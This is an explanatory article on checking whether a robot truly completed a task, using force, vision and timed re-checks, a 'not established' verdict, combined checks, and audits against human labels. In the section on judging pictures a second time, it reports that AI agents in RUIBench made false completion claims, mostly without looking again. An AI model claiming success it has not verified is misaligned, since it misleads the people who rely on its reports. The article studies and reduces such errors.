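| The gripper has let go | The fingers would still be closed, or the container would move with the hand | Gripper hides the contact |
| The container is staying put | Its position would change between two pictures | Delayed failure |

Some of this evidence is easy to collect only at the right moment. The robot can weigh the container with a force sensor in its wrist while holding it, but after the release it would have to pick the container up again. It should therefore compare the weight just before release with the weight at pickup.

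*RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate simulated robots, combines evidence in a similar way. When the task is to place a white mug, the rule checks whether the mug is near the centre, touches the table and has left the gripper.

Concrete claims also seem easier for a vision-language model to judge. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of questioning the model during simulated household tasks. The robot completed more tasks when the questions were about visible facts, such as whether it was holding the cup, than when they were about whether an action had succeeded.

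The claims must also specify which container and which shelf, because soup on the wrong shelf would satisfy all six claims in the table. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models and model set-ups that score robot behaviour, using 1,117 videos of real robots. The general-purpose models often lowered their scores when a robot dropped something, but hardly changed them when it put an object in the wrong place.

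### The order of the steps

```
compare the container's weight with its weight at pickup
open the gripper and withdraw the arm
look from the front and from the side
if the container is clear of the edge: press the lid lightly
wait 3 seconds without touching anything
look again from both angles

if evidence contradicts any claim:       FAILURE
else if evidence supports every claim:   SUCCESS
otherwise:                               NOT ESTABLISHED

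before a later step that relies on the result: look again
```

The robot looks before it presses because the press could knock the container down. Suppose a 600 g container has a base 10 cm across and a lid 12 cm across. If it stands fully on the shelf, it takes a press of about 30 N on the rim of the lid to tip it. If the base sticks out 3 cm over the edge, 3 N on the front of the rim is enough. A 10 N press would therefore spill the soup only in the second case.

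The robot waits after the press so that it can also detect any damage the press caused. Three seconds is long enough to catch most toppling. The last look is meant to catch slow leaks and later knocks, and the robot might take it before putting a second container in front of the first.

No experiment has tested this full sequence. The closest real system is probably VAP-TAMP, which Oloo and colleagues built for a mobile robot with one arm. Before each action, a vision-language model checks the facts the action depends on, and afterwards it checks the intended effects. For each fact, it answers five differently worded questions about the same picture. If the answers agree, the software checks whether the view is good enough to decide. If they disagree or the view is inadequate, the model suggests a direction, and the robot moves and looks again.

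In 100 trials of four household tasks, the robot succeeded in 88% with VAP-TAMP, compared with 76% with an earlier system that did not choose new views. In simulation, where the researchers deliberately made many actions fail, the robot succeeded in 66.5% of trials when it checked before and after each action, 53.0% when it checked only after and 41.5% when it checked only before. This supports checking again before a step that relies on an earlier result. But these figures measure how often the robot completed the task, not how often it wrongly reported success. The system also includes no physical tests or waiting period.

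### When the result is "not established"

Suppose steam covers the side camera's lens, so the robot can't tell how close the container is to the edge. It then has no evidence for or against the claim. If the check allows only two verdicts, either one would be a guess. A third verdict, "not established", lets the robot look for more evidence.

When evidence is missing, the robot should first look from another angle or wait for the steam to clear. If the evidence is still missing, it may repeat an action, but only one that does no harm if the task is already complete. For example, pressing a closed lid again is usually harmless, but placing a second container where the first may be standing can do harm. If no safe action is left, the robot should ask a person.

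The robot should take only a limited number of extra looks. Suppose each look wrongly passes 20% of failures, and the errors are independent. If the robot can look up to three times and stops at the first favourable result, it will pass about 49% of failures (1 − 0.8³). A new look should therefore count only if it shows something the earlier looks did not, and it should not cancel earlier evidence of a failure.

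Developers have to build the third verdict into the check, because models rarely produce it on their own. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) examined cases in which GPT-5.4 should have declined to act on an instruction. A common error was to treat an uncertain object as if the picture had confirmed it, and then plan a movement. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, none of the evaluators had a way to report that the decisive view was missing. Most of the evaluators that compared two pictures at a time still reported progress when the pictures showed nothing relevant to the task.

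One solution is to let the model output "cannot tell" for any claim and have ordinary code work out the verdict. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) lists reasons for a robot to decline a question, including the need to move an object or change the viewpoint. VAP-TAMP already checks whether the view is sufficient, but once the robot has used up its allowed viewpoints, it returns the majority answer anyway. A completion check should return "not established" at that point.

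AutoEval, the system that tests robot policies around the clock, has a limited version of this verdict. In some scenes, Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier to output "invalid" when something prevented the next trial, such as an object out of reach. The system could then call a person. In one 24-hour run with about 850 attempts, people had to step in three times, so asking for help can take little of people's time if it is rare. None of these studies measured how much a third verdict reduces false successes.

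### What two checks achieve together

The invented check from the start passes 95% of true successes and 20% of failures. Here, a second check has the same error rates, and the robot truly succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts. The combined result depends on whether an attempt must pass both checks and on how often both pass the same failure.

| Rule | True successes passed | False successes | False-success share |
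|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 66.5 | 6 | 8.3% |
| Both must pass, independent errors | 63.2 | 1.2 | 1.9% |
| Both must pass, half of the failures that fool the first also fool the second | 63.2 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Either may pass, independent errors | 69.8 | 10.8 | 13.4% |

If the two checks make errors independently, the second passes 20% of the 6 remaining failures, which leaves 1.2. If half of the 6 also pass the second check, 3 remain. About 63 true successes pass in both cases, provided the two checks reject good attempts independently. If every failure that passes the first check also passes the second, all 6 remain.

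Requiring all six soup claims to hold means more true successes are wrongly rejected. If the test for each claim independently rejects 5% of good placements, only about 74% (0.95⁶) pass all six, or about 51 of the 70 true successes. If those 5% are instead unclear cases, and another look settles four fifths of them correctly, each claim remains unclear in 1% of good placements and about 66 of the 70 pass.

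### Why a second sense helps more than a second model

Two models given the same picture are missing the same evidence. If the gripper hides the lid, neither can see it. Models also tend to misread the same pictures. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 vision-language models on a standard set of questions about images. Their vote was right 86.70% of the time, only 0.41 percentage points more often than the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the vote was always wrong although the best model was usually right, because related models made the same mistake and outvoted the best one. Separate training doesn't always prevent shared mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained models confidently agreed on the same wrong answer.

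A camera and a force sensor are less likely to fail together, since steam on the lens doesn't change the container's weight. A second angle can reveal a gap that the first one hides, and a later picture can show a fall that hadn't started when the first was taken. Liang and colleagues found that five evaluators that accept separate pictures from three cameras tracked progress better with a poor main view plus two other views than with a good main view alone. This gives some support for using several angles, though the test covered whether progress was rising or falling, not final verdicts.

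Different sensors can still share an error. If the same object detector selects the wrong container in both camera views, the second camera won't catch the mistake. If the hand stays over the lid, a picture taken three seconds later is no better than the first. The overlap of one half in the example above is an assumption, but a team can measure the overlap for its own robot by running both checks on the same labelled failures and counting how many pass both.

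Judging the same pictures a second time can help if the first judgment didn't use them properly. In *RUIBench*, 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false. On 23 of the tasks, a fresh judge received only the final pictures that the agents already had, and it recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model in a new context. The agents had made most of the false claims without taking another look. But a judge that rejected everything would catch all false claims, so these figures are useful only together with the share of correct claims that the judge accepts.

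### Automatic verdicts compared with human ones

AutoEval's main check uses a single image, but it provides one of the more detailed comparisons with human judgment. Zhou and colleagues used a success classifier only if its accuracy on test images exceeded 95%, and otherwise retrained it on images it had misjudged. They then evaluated six policies on five tasks, with 50 automatic and 50 human-run attempts for each combination.

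| Task | Successes in automatic evaluation (of 300) | Successes in human-run evaluation (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 46 | 46 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 47 | 47 |
| Open the drawer | 104 | 98 |
| Close the drawer | 165 | 153 |
| Fold the cloth | 46 | 35 |

Over all tasks, the automatic system reported 408 successes and people counted 379. The largest gap was for the policy Open π0 on the cloth task, which had 12 successes in the automatic evaluation and 3 in the human-run one, and fell from second place to fourth. This may be partly because people required a fold at least a quarter of the way across the diagonal, while the classifier only labeled the cloth as folded or not. Octo, one of the weakest policies, had 10 successes in the automatic evaluation and only 2 in the human-run one. Some of these differences may be chance. It is also impossible to tell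 from the totals how often wrong passes and wrong rejections cancelled out.

An audit should therefore sample both attempts the check passed and attempts it failed. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) did this for a detector that flags physically implausible contacts in simulations. One researcher watched 200 flagged and 200 unflagged episodes. Only an estimated 26% of the flagged episodes on one platform and 30% on the other contained a real fault. The study used the measured error rates to correct the policies' scores instead of discarding every flagged episode.

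The checks on single actions in *RUIBench* agreed with 149 human labels 88.6% of the time, with 97.3% agreement for grasps but only 80.0% for placements. Retrying failed actions automatically, as well as reporting them, lowered the share of failed episodes in which the robot claimed completion from 81.2% to 75.0%. Task success did not improve, and only 2 of 32 corrections rescued a failed grasp. A robot can grasp and release the soup correctly and still leave it on the wrong shelf, so the final check has to cover the whole task.

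### A laboratory robot that sees and feels

In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation*, Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues (2025) combined several senses to check whether a real robot had screwed a cap onto a vial or inserted a rack into a holder. A separate model judged the data from each sense, and a weighted vote decided whether the step succeeded. They tested each model and the combined check in about 50 trials per step, alternating between good and bad outcomes.

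| Step | Single senses | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Place cap on vial | Force 96%, vision 88%, touch 82% | 94% |
| Tighten cap | Force 94%, touch 76% | 100% |
| Align rack | Vision 95%, depth 80% | 95% |
| Insert rack | Force 94%, vision 90% | 91% |

The combination beat the best single sense only in the cap-tightening task, by three trials in 50, and chance may explain that gain. When two senses have unequal weights and the pass mark is one half, a vote between them gives the same result as the sense with the larger weight. A vote would also be a poor choice for the soup container, because good evidence that the container is on the shelf can't make up for an open lid.

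In 25 runs of the complete capping task, the robot sealed 22 vials, gave up on one and wrongly reported success on two. This means 8.3% of its 24 reported successes were false. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 27%.

Repeated testing may have contributed to these errors. The robot checked the cap after every quarter turn and stopped at the first positive result. Judging from the average times, it made about eight turns per run. If each test had a 1% chance of wrongly passing a loose cap, the chance of a false pass over eight turns would be almost 8%. A final test that does not rely on turning the cap, such as a gentle pull, might catch some of these errors, though the study did not include one.

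### What the extra evidence costs

For the soup container, withdrawing the arm might take 9 seconds, the press 5, the wait 3 and the two looks 2 each, for a total of 21 seconds per placement, or 35 minutes for 100 placements. The capping robot needed a camera, a wrist force sensor, two touch sensors and hundreds of labelled examples to train each model. A physical test can also disturb a good result.

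We can compare these losses by measuring them all in seconds. In the example with independent errors, the second check prevents 4.8 false successes per 100 attempts but rejects 3.3 more true ones. It runs only on the 72.5 attempts that pass the first check. If it takes 10 seconds and each wrongly rejected success wastes a minute, it adds about 925 seconds in total. It then saves time overall if a false success takes more than about 3 minutes to fix. If the checks share half of their errors, the second check prevents only 3 false successes, and the threshold rises to about 5 minutes. Cleaning up spilled soup probably takes longer than 5 minutes, but putting back a fallen spoon usually doesn't.

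Wan and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their survey, with verdicts that require fewer resources, come earlier and are more frequent tending to be less credible. The right balance depends on who uses the verdict.

| Use of the verdict | Harm from a false success | Harm from a rejected success | Costs worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to retry | Later steps build on a failure | A needless retry | A few seconds for another view; a physical test before steps that are hard to undo |
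| Labelling training data | The robot learns from a failure | One lost example | Slow checks after the attempt; many rejected successes |
| Publishing a score | The score is too high | The score is too low | People's time to label a random sample |
| Safety | Possible injury | A delay | Extra sensors, longer waits and a person's confirmation |

A score can contain some errors and still be useful for selecting training data. When Liang and colleagues ranked attempts by the final scores from several models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, the top tenth contained about twice the share of fully completed attempts that a random selection would. A team with plenty of recordings can keep only the best-scoring ones, even if it loses many good attempts. Using the score as a training reward is riskier. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a fixed learned reward increased both task success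 and the number of failures involving the wrong object.

A stricter check does not always make a published score more accurate. In the example with independent errors, the true success rate is 70%. One check alone gives 72.5%, but requiring both gives 64.4%, which is further from the true rate. To correct the score, the team needs to know how often its check wrongly passes attempts and how often it wrongly rejects them. Getting those rates from people takes a lot of work. Navasardyan and colleagues cite RoboArena, in which people compared seven policies over 600 episodes at seven institutions. They also note that the usual 20 to 30 real-world trials per policy are too few to tell policies apart reliably.

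*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes that, in its planned experiments, the automatic check should pass at most 2% of failures and at least 90% of true successes. People would label the videos without seeing the automatic score. If 70 of 100 attempts truly succeed, a check that just meets both targets would pass, on average, 63 of the successes and 0.6 of the 30 failures. Showing with 95% confidence that a check passes no more than 2% of failures takes about 150 labelled failures, even if the check rejects all of them.

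When safety is at stake, rejected successes matter much less. Fakhruldeen and colleagues warn that a badly capped vial could expose people to toxic chemicals, so two unsealed vials in 24 reported successes would be far too many. A robot handling such vials should treat "not established" as a reason to stop and ask a person, even if most of the vials they inspect turn out to be sealed.
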